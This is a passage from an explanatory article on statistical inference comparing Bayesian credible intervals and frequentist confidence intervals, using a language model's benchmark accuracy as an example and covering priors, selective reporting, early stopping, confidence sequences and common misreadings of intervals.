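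This kind of belief is harder to use in decisions. A company that wants to weigh the cost of a failure by its probability gets only lower and upper bounds on that probability, and for many questions these are 0 and 1. Validity, like coverage, is averaged over all data sets, so it doesn't rule out relevant subsets. Balch and colleagues acknowledge that methods with good frequentist properties can still give plainly counterintuitive answers. When the two bubbles from the submarine come up half a metre apart, the simple rule gives 50% belief to the interval between them, although only 5% of intervals of that length contain the hatch.

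## What does the Bayesian 95% depend on, and how often is it right?

Unlike Martin's kind of belief, posterior probability can be divided between the two halves of an interval, which makes it easier to use in decisions. But it depends on the prior, and Bayesians don't all mean the same thing by a prior.

### What a prior can stand for

For some Bayesians, a prior expresses a person's degrees of belief. Rubin (2019), in *Conditional calibration and the sage statistician*, describes it as a set of weights, one for each possible truth, that reflect what experts believe beforehand. The posterior 95% is how sure someone with those beliefs should be, after seeing the data, that the interval contains the true value. Two engineers with different beliefs can give different 95% intervals from the same test data without either making a mistake. Nothing guarantees that 95% of an engineer's intervals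 will contain the true values.

A prior can also be a conventional starting point, for people who have no definite beliefs or want to keep them out of the analysis. Haußmann and colleagues describe two ways to choose one. Objective Bayesians follow standard rules designed to let the data contribute as much information as possible. The maximum-entropy method gives the least informative distribution that fits the known facts, which is the uniform prior if the only known fact is that accuracy lies between 0 and 1. In *From Hume to Jaynes*, Costa (2025) defends the related view of the physicist E. T. Jaynes that probability extends logic to incomplete information. On this reading, the posterior 95% follows from the data and a stated starting point, whoever does the calculation.

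Liu, Williams and Hannig (2025) report in *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* that psychologists often use default priors and rarely explain how their priors relate to their beliefs. People usually justify Bayes' theorem as a consistent way to update genuine knowledge. Liu and colleagues think this justification no longer applies when the prior is only a tool, so the intervals need a different one, such as a good success rate.

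Finally, a prior can describe the actual spread of θ over a population of similar cases, such as the accuracies of all the models a laboratory tested last year. The posterior 95% is then a frequency, because 95% of the models in this population that score 18 out of 20 have an accuracy inside the interval. A frequentist can accept this, as with the medical test. Statisticians can estimate the spread from data on other cases, such as public benchmark results, a method called empirical Bayes. But someone still has to decide which cases are similar enough to include.

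### Four priors for 18 right answers

A Beta(a, b) prior works like a stock of imaginary answers, a of them right and b wrong. After 18 right and 2 wrong answers, the posterior mean is

(a + 18) / (a + b + 20)

The table shows how the conclusion changes with the prior. The intervals are equal-tailed.

| Prior | Posterior | Mean | 95% credible interval | Probability that θ exceeds 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
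| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | Beta(19, 3) | 0.86 | 0.70 to 0.97 | 82% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | Beta(18.5, 2.5) | 0.88 | 0.72 to 0.98 | 87% |
| Uniform in log-odds | Beta(18, 2) | 0.90 | 0.74 to 0.99 | 92% |
| Earlier versions, Beta(60, 40) | Beta(78, 42) | 0.65 | 0.56 to 0.73 | under 0.1% |

The uniform prior adds one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one, which lowers the mean from 0.90 to 0.86. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) warns that this prior may pull estimates too far towards 50% when a sample is small and nearly all the results go one way. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) points out that removing the imaginary answers gives the frequentist limits. The Clopper-Pearson interval takes its lower end from the uniform-prior posterior without the imaginary right answer, and its upper end from the same posterior without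 the imaginary wrong one.

The Beta(60, 40) prior comes from 100 answers by earlier versions of the model, of which 60 were right. It outweighs the new test by five to one:

(100/120) × 0.60 + (20/120) × 0.90 = 0.65

This prior treats the 100 earlier answers as if the new version had given them. Those answers show fairly precisely how accurate the earlier versions were, but not how much accuracy changes between versions. If accuracy often changes a lot, the prior should be much wider. Beta(6, 4), which has the same mean but the weight of only ten answers, would give a posterior mean of 0.80.

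### Uniform on which scale?

The uniform prior makes an accuracy between 90% and 91% exactly as plausible as one between 98% and 99%. But statisticians often work with the log-odds of a proportion, ln(θ/(1 − θ)). On this scale, 50% is 0, 90% is 2.2 and 99% is 4.6. The step from 98% to 99% halves the number of errors and covers 0.70 units, while the step from 90% to 91% removes a tenth of the errors and covers only 0.12. A prior that is uniform in log-odds therefore makes the range from 98% to 99% six times as plausible as the range from 90% to 91%. As a density for accuracy, it is proportional to

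1 / (θ(1 − θ))

Jeffreys' prior is uniform on yet another scale, arcsin √θ (Hofer and Held, 2022, *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score*).

Statisticians haven't agreed on a default prior. According to *Frequentist Evaluation of Intervals Estimated for a Binomial Parameter*, Geisser preferred the prior that is uniform in the proportion, while Copas objected that its intervals don't automatically have good coverage. The prior that is uniform in the log-odds gives no interval after a perfect score, because its posterior has an infinite total.

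### A near-perfect model that the interval never contains

If a language model answers all 20 questions correctly, the uniform prior gives a posterior of Beta(21, 1). The probability that θ is below some value t is then t²¹, so the ends of the equal-tailed 95% interval are

0.025^(1/21) = 0.839

0.975^(1/21) = 0.9988

Suppose the model's underlying accuracy is 0.9995, so that it gets one question in 2,000 wrong. It will get a perfect score on 99% of such tests, and the interval for a perfect score ends at 0.9988, just below the true value. Any lower score gives an interval that ends lower still. Coverage is therefore zero at θ = 0.9995 and at every other accuracy above 0.9988. Just below 0.9988, coverage is about 98%.

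The average coverage is still 95%, as the averaging identity implies, because such models are rare under the uniform prior. If 100,000 models had accuracies spread evenly from 0 to 1, about 4,762 of them would get a perfect score. Of these, about 119 would have an accuracy above 0.9988 and another 119 would be below 0.839. The interval is therefore right for 95% of the models with perfect scores, but it always misses the most accurate ones.

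The gap at the top comes from cutting 2.5% off each end of the posterior, even though this posterior is highest at θ = 1. A one-sided claim can cut the whole 5% off the lower end instead. After a perfect score, the claim is then that the accuracy is at least 0.867, and claims made this way are right on every test of the 0.9995 model. Cutting the 5% off the upper end gives the claim that the accuracy is at most 0.9976, and claims made that way are always wrong for this model.

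The highest-density interval contains the values with the highest posterior density, which makes it the shortest 95% interval. After a perfect score, it also runs from 0.867 to 1, so its coverage at an accuracy of 0.9995 is 99%. But when a model with an accuracy below 0.867 gets a perfect score by chance, the interval misses its true accuracy. A model with an accuracy of 85%, for example, gets a perfect score 4% of the time.

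This solution also depends on the scale. In log-odds, the same posterior peaks at an accuracy of about 95%, and its highest-density interval runs from 0.801 to 0.998, which again excludes 0.9995. An equal-tailed interval doesn't depend on the scale. With Jeffreys' prior, the equal-tailed interval after a perfect score ends at about 0.99998, so the gap is smaller but still there.

Hofer and Held compared eleven intervals with a score that penalises width and misses, with larger penalties for misses further from the true proportion. With ten trials and equal weight on all true proportions, the equal-tailed interval from the uniform prior did best. When they weighted the proportions by Jeffreys' prior, which favours values near 0 and 1, the equal-tailed Jeffreys interval came first and the uniform prior's highest-density interval second. In both cases the weights matched the winning interval's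 prior, so the result is partly built into the comparison.

### When the prior doesn't match the cases

The 95% average is guaranteed only if the prior matches the cases people actually meet. Lei and Si (2025), in *Calibrating hierarchical Bayesian domain inference for a proportion*, calculated how large the effect of a mismatch can be in estimates for small areas or groups where data are scarce, such as infection rates in individual counties. One of their priors is a normal distribution for the log-odds with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which puts 95% of its probability on proportions between 12% and 88%. With this prior, the 95% credible intervals contained the true proportion at least 95% of the time only when it was between about 24% and 75%. If true proportions were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the intervals would contain them 81% of the time with samples of five and 88% with samples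 of 50.

These calculations are correct. About three-quarters of the prior's probability lies in the range with good coverage, so average coverage would be 95% if the true proportions followed the prior. The Beta(60, 40) prior gives poor coverage over a much wider range than the uniform prior does. Even a perfect score on 20 questions gives an equal-tailed interval that ends at 0.75, so the interval never contains a model's true accuracy if that accuracy is above 75%.

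### How Bayesians reply

A Bayesian can reply, as with the satellites, that the developer didn't ask about coverage at an accuracy of 0.9995, because the developer knows only the model's score. If near-perfect models are as rare as the uniform prior assumes, a model with that accuracy is one of the exceptions. If such models are common, the developer should use a prior that allows for them.

Here too, the reply is weaker when the prior is a convention, because then nobody has actually claimed that near-perfect models are rare.

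Changing the prior can also create new problems. Costa discusses a prior that Harold Jeffreys proposed in 1939 for laws that might hold without exception. It gives a probability of one half to θ = 1 and spreads the other half evenly from 0 to 1. After n successes and no failures, the probability that θ is exactly 1 is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After 20 right answers, the probability that the accuracy is exactly 100% is 21/22, or 95.5%, so the single value 100% is a 95% credible set by itself. That set excludes the true value for the model with an accuracy of 0.9995. Costa objects that the size of Jeffreys' lump is arbitrary and that data can't determine it.

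Bayesians can also report how much the result depends on the prior, as the earlier table does for 18 right answers. The accuracy probably exceeds 80% under the three default priors but almost certainly doesn't under the prior from earlier versions. The main question is therefore whether the earlier versions are a good guide to the current one.

Liu and colleagues doubt that checking a conclusion against different priors settles much, because researchers usually try a small, arbitrary collection, and someone can almost always find a prior extreme enough to overturn the conclusion. They recommend adjusting credible regions until the coverage is at least 95% at every parameter value, which protects against a mismatched prior. However, the posterior probability of an adjusted region may no longer be 95%.

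Lei and Si build on a method that Yu and Hoff proposed in 2018, which uses the prior only to make intervals shorter. A 95% procedure can miss 5% of the time at each θ, and the method uses the prior to divide these misses between the two tails. The intervals are shorter when θ is likely under the prior and longer elsewhere. For normal data, coverage stays at exactly 95% for each group, so a bad prior makes the intervals longer but doesn't lower their coverage. For proportions, Lei and Si had to use approximations. Their intervals had better coverage than ordinary credible intervals but were wider.

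### Coverage as a check

Many Bayesians use coverage to test their methods but don't treat it as what the 95% means, an approach called calibrated Bayes. In *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*, Rubin (1984) wanted applied statisticians to be "Bayesian in principle and calibrated to the real world in practice".

Little (2011), in *Calibrated Bayes, for Statistics in General, and Missing Data in Particular*, proposes a division of labour. Bayes' theorem gives a clear route from an assumed model to a conclusion, but it offers no built-in protection if the model is bad. Little would therefore use Bayesian methods to draw conclusions under a model, and frequentist methods to develop and check the model. The "model" here includes the prior. Little takes part of this idea from a 1980 paper by George Box, who split the joint probability in two:

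p(data, θ | model) = p(data | model) × p(θ | data, model)

The last factor is the posterior. The factor before it is the probability of the data under the model, calculated before seeing the data. If data at least as extreme as those observed had a very low probability under the model, that is a reason to doubt the model.

With the Beta(60, 40) prior, the probability of 18 or more right answers was 0.7% before the test. A calibrated Bayesian would therefore question whether the earlier versions are a good guide to the new one before publishing an interval of 0.56 to 0.73. The same check doesn't help much with a uniform prior, because all 21 possible scores are then equally probable and none would be surprising. Little notes that Box's check has problems with uninformative priors, and that its result can depend on the prior even when the posterior hardly does.

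Rubin (1984) proposed instead simulating new data from the posterior and checking whether the observed data look typical. Under Beta(78, 42), a new test of 20 questions would give 18 or more right answers 1.8% of the time. This low probability also casts doubt on the prior, but less strongly, because the posterior has already moved towards the observed score.

In the 2019 paper, Rubin imagines a table with one column for each possible truth, filled with data sets simulated under that truth. A follower of Neyman requires coverage of at least 95% in every column, while a Bayesian looks only at the simulated data sets that match the observed one and weights them by the prior. Rubin suggests that a procedure may need good coverage only for truths that could plausibly have produced the observed data, a compromise he calls conditional calibration.

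By this standard, zero coverage at 0.9995 matters after a perfect score, which a model that accurate would get 99% of the time, but not after a score of 10 out of 20, which it would practically never get. This is a good reason to report 0.867 to 1 after a perfect score instead of the equal-tailed interval. Rubin acknowledges that the idea is hard to make precise. When he had an office next to Neyman's at Berkeley in the 1970s, Neyman told him that this kind of conditioning was essentially impossible to define correctly.

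### Using a set of priors

Someone who can't justify a single prior can calculate the posterior for each prior in a set and report the range of answers, an approach known as imprecise probability. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses it to estimate how reliable language models are, and gives upper and lower bounds instead of one posterior.

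They illustrate the idea with a coin and the set of all Beta(a, b) priors in which a and b both lie between 1 and 3. The same set can be applied to 18 right answers out of 20:

| Quantity | Lowest, from Beta(1, 3) | Highest, from Beta(3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Probability that θ exceeds 0.8 | 50% | 87% |

The range from 0.61 to 0.97 has a posterior probability of at least 95% under every prior in the set. It is wider than the uniform prior's interval, 0.70 to 0.97, because it also reflects uncertainty about the prior. More data would shrink the difference. After 1,800 right answers out of 2,000, the lowest and highest posterior means are a tenth of a percentage point apart.

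Choosing which priors to include in the set still takes judgement. Adding the Beta(60, 40) prior would lower the smallest probability that the accuracy is above 80% from 50% to under 0.1%. A set that contained every possible prior would allow any probability from 0 to 100%, and no amount of data would narrow that range.

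## What happens to each 95% when results are selected or testing stops early?

In the examples so far, researchers fixed the amount of data in advance and reported every result. But researchers often publish only their significant findings, and those who check their data as they come in may stop collecting once the answer looks clear. Coverage is a success rate over all the data sets that a plan could produce. It can therefore change when readers see only some of those data sets, or when researchers use the results so far to decide how much more to collect. A posterior probability depends only on the observed data and the prior, so in principle neither practice affects it, although how well this protects it depends on how good the prior is.

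### Coverage among significant results

Suppose again that estimates have a standard error of 1 and true effects follow N(0, 1). An estimate is significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 from zero, so its 95% confidence interval excludes zero. The table shows the expected results of 10,000 such studies.

| Studies | Interval contains the true effect | Interval misses it | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
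| 1,658 significant | 1,339 | 319 | 80.8% |
| 8,342 not significant | 8,161 | 181 | 97.8% |
| All 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 | 95% |

An interval misses when the error of the estimate is larger than 1.96. For positive estimates, the share of significant results that miss is

P(error > 1.96 and x > 1.96) / P(x > 1.96) = 0.0159 / 0.0829 = 0.192

and the share for negative estimates is the same. A journal that printed only significant results would therefore have almost four times the advertised error rate. The 95% credible interval under the N(0, 1) prior, x/2 ± 1.39, contains the true effect in 95% of the studies in every row.

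Coverage among significant results depends on the size of the true effect. It is 0% when the true effect is 0, 84% when it is 1 standard error, 95% when it is 2 and 97% when it is 3. Van Zwet and Cator (2020) prove in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* that coverage is below 95% whenever the true effect is smaller than 1.96 standard errors. A study of such an effect has at most about a 50% chance of reaching significance (its power). They also prove that average coverage among significant results is below 95% in any field where effects become steadily rarer as their size in standard errors grows.

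Significance is still not a relevant subset, because coverage among significant results is above 95% for some values of θ.

### Dawid's selection paradox

In 1994 Philip Dawid pointed out that a posterior distribution is the same whether researchers chose the quantity in advance or picked it because of the data. The reason is visible in Bayes' theorem:

p(θ | x, reported) ∝ P(reported | x, θ) × p(x | θ) × p(θ)

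If the decision to report depends only on the estimate x, the first factor is the same for every θ, so it cancels when the result is rescaled. A reader who has already seen the estimate then learns nothing more about θ from knowing that the journal prints only significant results.

The same algebra applies to the flat prior but gives a bad answer. The flat-prior interval is x ± 1.96, so it also contains only 80.8% of the true effects behind significant results. Under the flat prior, enormous effects are the norm, so almost every estimate would be significant and selection would remove almost nothing. *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) reports Dawid's own view of the paradox: a Bayesian answer is unreasonable whenever it matches an unreasonable frequentist one. Dawid blamed the prior for this rather than the updating.

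*A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* (Senn, 2008) illustrates the paradox with ten drugs. Their true activities follow N(0, 1), and each measurement has an error variance of 4, so the posterior mean is a fifth of the measured activity. Senn simulated 1,000 experiments, picking a drug at random in half of them and the drug with the highest measurement in the other half. The average true activity was about a fifth of the measurement in both cases (0.19 and 0.20). The top drug's measurement needs a large correction because it is high, but it needs no further correction for having been selected as the highest.

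The number of drugs compared doesn't affect the posterior under this prior, although many people feel it should. Senn explains that the prior treats the whole population of drug activities as already known, so the other nine results add no information about the best drug. They do add information if the ten drugs belong to one chemical class whose average activity is unknown. Suppose the error variance is ½, the best drug measures 3 and the other nine average 1. If the drugs are independent, the posterior mean for the best one is 2. If nine-tenths of the variation in activity is between classes, it drops to 1.4, because the other nine results are evidence that the class is mediocre. A developer who tests ten versions of a language model and reports the top score must also choose whether to treat the versions as independent or related.

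The paradox also requires a new θ for each study. A laboratory might instead repeat one study until it gets a significant estimate and publish only that. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) describes work by Mandel and Rinott showing that selection affects Bayesian inference when the parameter stays the same across attempts. The analyst must then divide the likelihood at each θ by the power at that θ, because every published estimate is significant whatever θ is. An estimate of 3 is normally 90 times as probable under an effect of 3 as under no effect. The power is 85% for an effect of 3 and 5% for no effect, so dividing by it reduces the ratio to about 5.

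### Where the right prior could come from

There is enough data from medical trials to estimate the actual mix of effects. In *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials*, van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues (2023) took the main results of 23,551 trials from the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews and divided each estimate by its standard error. This ratio equals the true effect, measured in standard errors, plus random noise that follows N(0, 1), so removing the noise from the distribution of the ratios leaves the distribution of the true effects.

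The median power was 13%. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true effect in an estimated 89% of the significant trials and 97% of the others. Significant trials made up 29% of all trials, so the overall average is still about 95%. When the p-value was between 0.01 and 0.05, half of the trials overstated the effect by at least 56%, and an exact repeat would have had a 37% chance of reaching significance in the same direction.

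These figures assume that the estimates are unbiased and that small effects are more common than large ones. They apply to a new trial only if nothing sets it apart from those in the database. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, use the estimated distribution as a prior to build intervals with 95% coverage at each observed ratio. They expect some frequentists and some Bayesians to object to treating a trial as one of 20,000. *Evaluating a shrinkage estimator for the treatment effect in clinical trials* tests the method differently, using groups of Cochrane trials that study the same question, and gives it some support. It finds poor coverage among significant trials and better results from the proposed estimator.

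Selection is a problem again when the only available results have already been selected. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals*, worked with 326,060 results from medical abstracts, where significant findings are heavily over-represented. They used only estimates at least 2.1 standard errors from zero and assumed that, above this point, a result's size doesn't affect its chance of being reported. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, since a researcher might compute 20 results and report only the largest.

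In one of their examples, a treatment to remove drug-resistant bacteria appeared to cut the infection rate by 30% in a trial (95% interval 4% to 48%). Their corrected estimate is about 20%, and they put the chance that an identical trial would be significant in the same direction at 31% to 33%. So a Bayesian can ignore selection when the prior is known, but not when it has to be learned from published results.

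### The false coverage rate

Yoav Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli proposed a frequentist correction in 2005 that needs no prior. It controls the false coverage rate, which is the expected proportion of reported intervals that miss their parameters. Researchers who study m parameters and select R of them calculate each selected interval at the level

1 − 0.05 × R/m

With 1,658 significant results out of 10,000, the level is 99.2% and the intervals are x ± 2.64. About 96% of them contain the true effect. If every true effect were zero, only about 500 results would be significant. The intervals would then be x ± 3.02, and 95% of the selected intervals would contain zero. The guarantee holds only under some conditions on how researchers select results and how the results depend on each other.

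The corrected intervals are 35% wider than the ordinary ones and almost twice as wide as the credible interval, which uses the N(0, 1) prior. Their 95% coverage is an average over the selected results and doesn't hold for every effect size. In the first example, only about 83% of the corrected intervals for selected results contain the true effect when it is very close to zero. Frostig and Benjamini (2025), in *Improving the false coverage rate adjusted confidence intervals*, reduce the extra width for results selected for passing a threshold in one direction. Their intervals are close to the corrected ones at the inner end and to the ordinary ones at the outer end.

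### Repeated looks at the data

Suppose a treatment has no effect, and researchers test it at the 5% level at equally spaced points as the data come in, stopping at the first significant result. The chance of a false positive is 8% with up to two tests, 14% with up to five, and about 37% with up to 100. The same percentages apply to intervals. If researchers calculate an ordinary 95% interval at each of five such points, there is a 14% chance that at least one will miss the true effect, whatever its size.

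Researchers who plan when to check their data can require stronger evidence at each check. Keeping the overall false-positive rate at 5% raises the cutoff from 1.96 standard errors for one check to 2.18 for two and 2.41 for five. But whether a result is significant then depends on plans the researchers may never carry out. Berger (2024), in *Learning Statistics From Counterexamples*, describes a scientist whose 100 observations give an estimate 2 standard errors from zero. The result is significant if the scientist always meant to stop at 100, but not if a disappointing result would have led to another 100 observations, because the cutoff is then 2.18.

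In Berger's other example, two scientists with different but complete plans watch a student collect 9 successes and 3 failures, such as 9 heads and 3 tails from a coin. They want to know whether heads are more likely than tails. One had planned to stop after 12 tosses, so the p-value is the probability of at least 9 heads in 12 tosses of a fair coin, or 299/4,096 = 0.073. The other had planned to stop at the third tail, so the p-value is the probability of at least 9 heads before the third tail. This means at most 2 tails in the first 11 tosses, which has a probability of 67/2,048 = 0.033. Only the second scientist's result is significant at the 5% level.

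The 95% confidence intervals for the probability of heads also differ. The Clopper-Pearson method gives 0.43 to 0.95 under the first plan and 0.48 to 0.95 under the second.

### The likelihood principle

The likelihoods under the two plans are

220 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³ and 55 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³

The two scientists' likelihoods differ only by a constant factor, which cancels in Bayes' theorem. With a uniform prior, both get a 95% credible interval of 0.46 to 0.91 and a 4.6% probability that heads are no more likely than tails.

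According to the likelihood principle, all the evidence that an experiment provides about θ is in the likelihood, and proportional likelihoods provide the same evidence, so the reason for stopping is irrelevant once the data are in. In 1962 Allan Birnbaum derived the principle from two ideas that most statisticians accepted. One is that only the experiment actually performed matters, as with Cox's two instruments. The other is that a summary containing all the sample's information about θ can replace the full data. Deborah Mayo disputes the derivation. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) quotes the Bayesian Jimmie Savage, who first thought the irrelevance of stopping rules "patently wrong" but later could hardly believe that anyone resisted it.

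The principle has practical advantages. *The Likelihood Principle* (Berger and Wolpert, 1988) points out that a frequentist can't analyse a data set if the experimenter died without recording the stopping rule. If a trial produces convincing evidence before its planned end, a frequentist must also choose between continuing a possibly harmful experiment and losing the error guarantee.

Stopping early leaves the likelihood unchanged only if the decision to stop depends solely on the data collected so far. Someone who collects all the data and then discards the observations made after the running average peaked has used later data to choose the stopping point, and this changes the likelihood.

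A Bayesian result can also depend on the stopping plan through the prior. Jeffreys' prior depends on the Fisher information, which differs between the two coin-tossing plans. With this prior, the posterior mean is 0.73 when the plan is 12 tosses and 0.76 when the plan is to wait for three tails. *Safe Testing* (2019) notes that, from a purely Bayesian perspective, priors that depend on the planned sample size don't allow early stopping.

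*Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation* (Kristensen and Parner, 2025) questions how the principle is usually applied to clinical trials. In its example, a trial stops halfway if the average result exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is unrelated to the treatment's effect under the prior, the posterior is the same as for a trial with no halfway check. If the two are related, perhaps because investigators set thresholds with the likely effect in mind, the posterior mean includes a correction much like the frequentist correction for bias.

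### An experimenter who won't stop

In the best-known objection to ignoring the stopping rule, an experimenter who wants to show that an effect exists keeps collecting data until the average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. This is certain to happen eventually even if the true effect is zero, though it may take an enormous number of observations. A Bayesian with a flat prior then reports a 95% credible interval that excludes zero. The interval's coverage is therefore zero when the effect is zero, and Berger and Wolpert accept that it is also very low for effects close to zero.

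With a proper prior, the averaging identity still holds under this stopping rule, and the low coverage near zero affects few cases. A Bayesian can also give an effect of exactly zero some prior probability. Berger and Wolpert suggest that the experimenter's strange choice of stopping rule may be a reason to do so.

The conclusion changes if the prior gives a probability of one half to an effect of exactly zero and spreads the rest as N(0, 1). Suppose each observation has a standard deviation of 1 and the experimenter stops with an average 1.96 standard errors from zero. The posterior probability of no effect is then 60% after 100 observations and 94% after 10,000. With 10,000 observations, that average is only about 0.02 from zero, which is much more likely if there is no effect than if the effect is a typical draw from N(0, 1).

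The frequentist objection still applies to default priors. Someone who uses a flat prior to avoid making assumptions gets no warning when results are selected or testing stops early, and the experimenter can rely on that.

### Confidence sequences

Frequentists can also allow stopping at any time, by making a stronger promise. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size n, that all contain θ together with a probability of at least 95%. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains the difference from ordinary intervals by the position of "for every n":

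Ordinary intervals: for every n, P(θ in Cₙ) ≥ 0.95

Confidence sequence: P(θ in Cₙ for every n) ≥ 0.95

If the effect is zero, the determined experimenter now has at most a 5% chance of ever getting an interval that excludes it.

One construction, for observations with a standard deviation of 1, tests every possible value of θ as the data arrive. It compares the probability of the data under that value with their average probability under alternatives spread around it as N(0, 1). If the value is the true one, the ratio of the second probability to the first behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays fair games. Such a gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The interval contains all the values for which the ratio is still below 20:

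average ± √( (n + 1) × ln(400(n + 1)) ) / n

After 100 observations, the confidence sequence gives the average ± 0.33, compared with ± 0.20 for an ordinary interval. It takes about 306 observations for the confidence sequence to narrow to ± 0.20. The table gives the distance from the estimate to either end of the interval after 100 observations.

| Plan | Distance in standard errors |
|---|---|
| One look | 1.96 |
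| Five planned looks | 2.41 |
| Any number of looks, at any time | 3.27 |

Spreading the alternatives more narrowly lowers the last figure to about 3.0 but widens the intervals at some other sample sizes. The number of standard errors on each side of the estimate has to keep growing, because the estimate will eventually stray from the true value by more than any fixed number of them. This growth can be very slow, and *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) constructs bounds that grow at the slowest possible rate. The resulting intervals still shrink to zero width as data accumulate, and they don't require the data to be normal. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) develops a large-sample version for problems where exact guarantees are usually impossible, such as estimating causal effects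 from observational data.

The 95% in a confidence sequence is still an average over all possible runs, including those that never stop early. *Conditional Inference for Secondary Outcomes Based on the Testing Result* (2025) finds that intervals designed for trials with planned interim looks at the data have the right coverage overall, but not necessarily among the trials that stop early. If a treatment has no effect and a trial stops early only when its interval excludes zero, the interval is wrong in every trial that stops early.

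## How do researchers read confidence intervals, and which readings are mistakes?

The 95% in a confidence interval describes a procedure, so readers need to know how researchers selected their results and when they stopped collecting data. Readers who think it describes the particular interval they are reading have no reason to ask. Surveys suggest that most researchers make this mistake or a related one, although statisticians disagree about which survey answers should count as mistakes.

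### What the surveys found

Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014), in *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, gave a questionnaire to 442 first-year psychology students, 34 master's students and 120 researchers at Dutch universities. In it, a fictitious professor reports a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.4 for a mean. Respondents marked six statements as true or false, where "false" meant that the statement doesn't follow logically from the professor's result. Hoekstra and colleagues scored all six as false. The table shows how many respondents marked each statement true, excluding two researchers whose answers were incomplete or contradictory.

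| Statement (shortened) | First-year students | Master's students | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The true mean is above 0 with at least 95% probability | 51% | 32% | 38% |
| 2. The true mean is exactly 0 with less than 5% probability | 55% | 44% | 47% |
| 3. The hypothesis that the true mean is 0 is likely to be wrong | 73% | 68% | 86% |
| 4. The true mean is between 0.1 and 0.4 with 95% probability | 58% | 50% | 59% |
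| 5. We can be 95% confident that it is between 0.1 and 0.4 | 49% | 50% | 55% |
| 6. If we repeated the experiment, the true mean would fall between 0.1 and 0.4 95% of the time | 66% | 79% | 58% |

The researchers marked an average of 3.45 statements true, almost the same as the first-year students (3.51), who had never taken a class in statistical inference. About 2% of all respondents rejected all six. Researchers who rated themselves as more experienced did no better. The correlation between experience and errors was 0.04, with a 99% confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.27, so experience might still help a little.

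Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond psychology*, found similar results among 1,479 students and researchers from many fields in China. About half of them saw an interval from 0.1 to 0.4 for the difference between two groups, and the others saw one from −0.1 to 0.4, which includes zero. At least one of four false statements was marked true by 94% of those who saw the first interval and 91% of those who saw the second. Error rates were similar across fields and levels of education. Respondents were fairly sure of their answers, rating their certainty above 3.8 out of 5 on average. Only 35% of those who started the survey finished it, so the results may not represent Chinese researchers in general.

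These percentages are close to what guessing would produce. Someone who tosses a coin for each answer has a 1 in 64 chance (1.6%) of rejecting all six Dutch statements, and a 15 in 16 chance (94%) of marking at least one of the four Chinese statements true. The totals therefore don't show whether people have a definite wrong belief or don't know what a confidence interval is.

The broadest summary is *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 55 studies. About 12 of these, with over 5,700 participants, looked at confidence intervals. In surveys of medical residents, plastic surgery residents and nursing teachers in the United States, between 12% and 46% answered the questions about confidence intervals correctly. The reviewers didn't combine the results into one error rate because the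 studies' questions and participants differed so much.

### Where the misreadings go wrong

According to Statement 4, there is a 95% probability that the computed interval contains the true mean. This doesn't follow from Professor Bumbledorf's report without a prior. Suppose the estimate of 0.25 comes from a normal distribution with a standard error of 0.077. The statement is true under a flat prior, but if the true means in the professor's field are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the probability is 27%. Statements 1 and 2 also need a prior.

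Statement 6 implies that the true mean changes from one experiment to the next. In fact the interval changes and the true mean is constant, so the true mean lies between 0.1 and 0.4 either every time or never.

**Future estimates.** Some people expect 95% of the estimates from future studies to fall inside the interval. Lytsy and colleagues describe two studies, with about 740 participants in total, that found this belief among researchers in psychology, behavioural science and medicine. The true figure for two studies of the same size is 83.4% on average:

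1. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent estimates of θ from the two studies, both normal with a standard error of 1.
2. Their difference, x₂ − x₁, is normal with mean 0. Its variance is 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2, or 1.414.
3. The second estimate falls inside x₁ ± 1.96 if the difference is smaller than 1.96 in either direction, which is 1.96/1.414 = 1.386 standard deviations.
4. A normal quantity is within 1.386 standard deviations of its mean 83.4% of the time.

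P(|x₂ − x₁| < 1.96) = P(|Z| < 1.386) = 0.834, where Z follows N(0, 1)

The chance that the range includes the second estimate is below 95% because both estimates contain random error, while the true value doesn't. To include it 95% of the time, the range would have to be x₁ ± 2.77 standard errors.

The 83.4% is also an average over many first studies. If the first estimate is exactly right, its interval will contain 95% of later estimates from studies of the same size. If it is off by two standard errors, the interval will contain only 48% of them. The average rises to 92% when the later studies are four times as large as the first, and falls to 62% when they are a quarter as large.

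Two 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference between the estimates is significant, though people often take overlap to mean that it isn't. Greenland and colleagues give an example with intervals of 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84. The estimates are 3 and 12, with standard errors of 1 and 4, so the difference is 9. The intervals overlap because the estimates are less than 1.96 × (1 + 4) = 9.8 apart. But the standard error of the difference between independent estimates is √(1² + 4²) = 4.12, so a difference of 1.96 × 4.12 = 8.1 is enough for significance. The p-value for the difference of 9 is 0.03.

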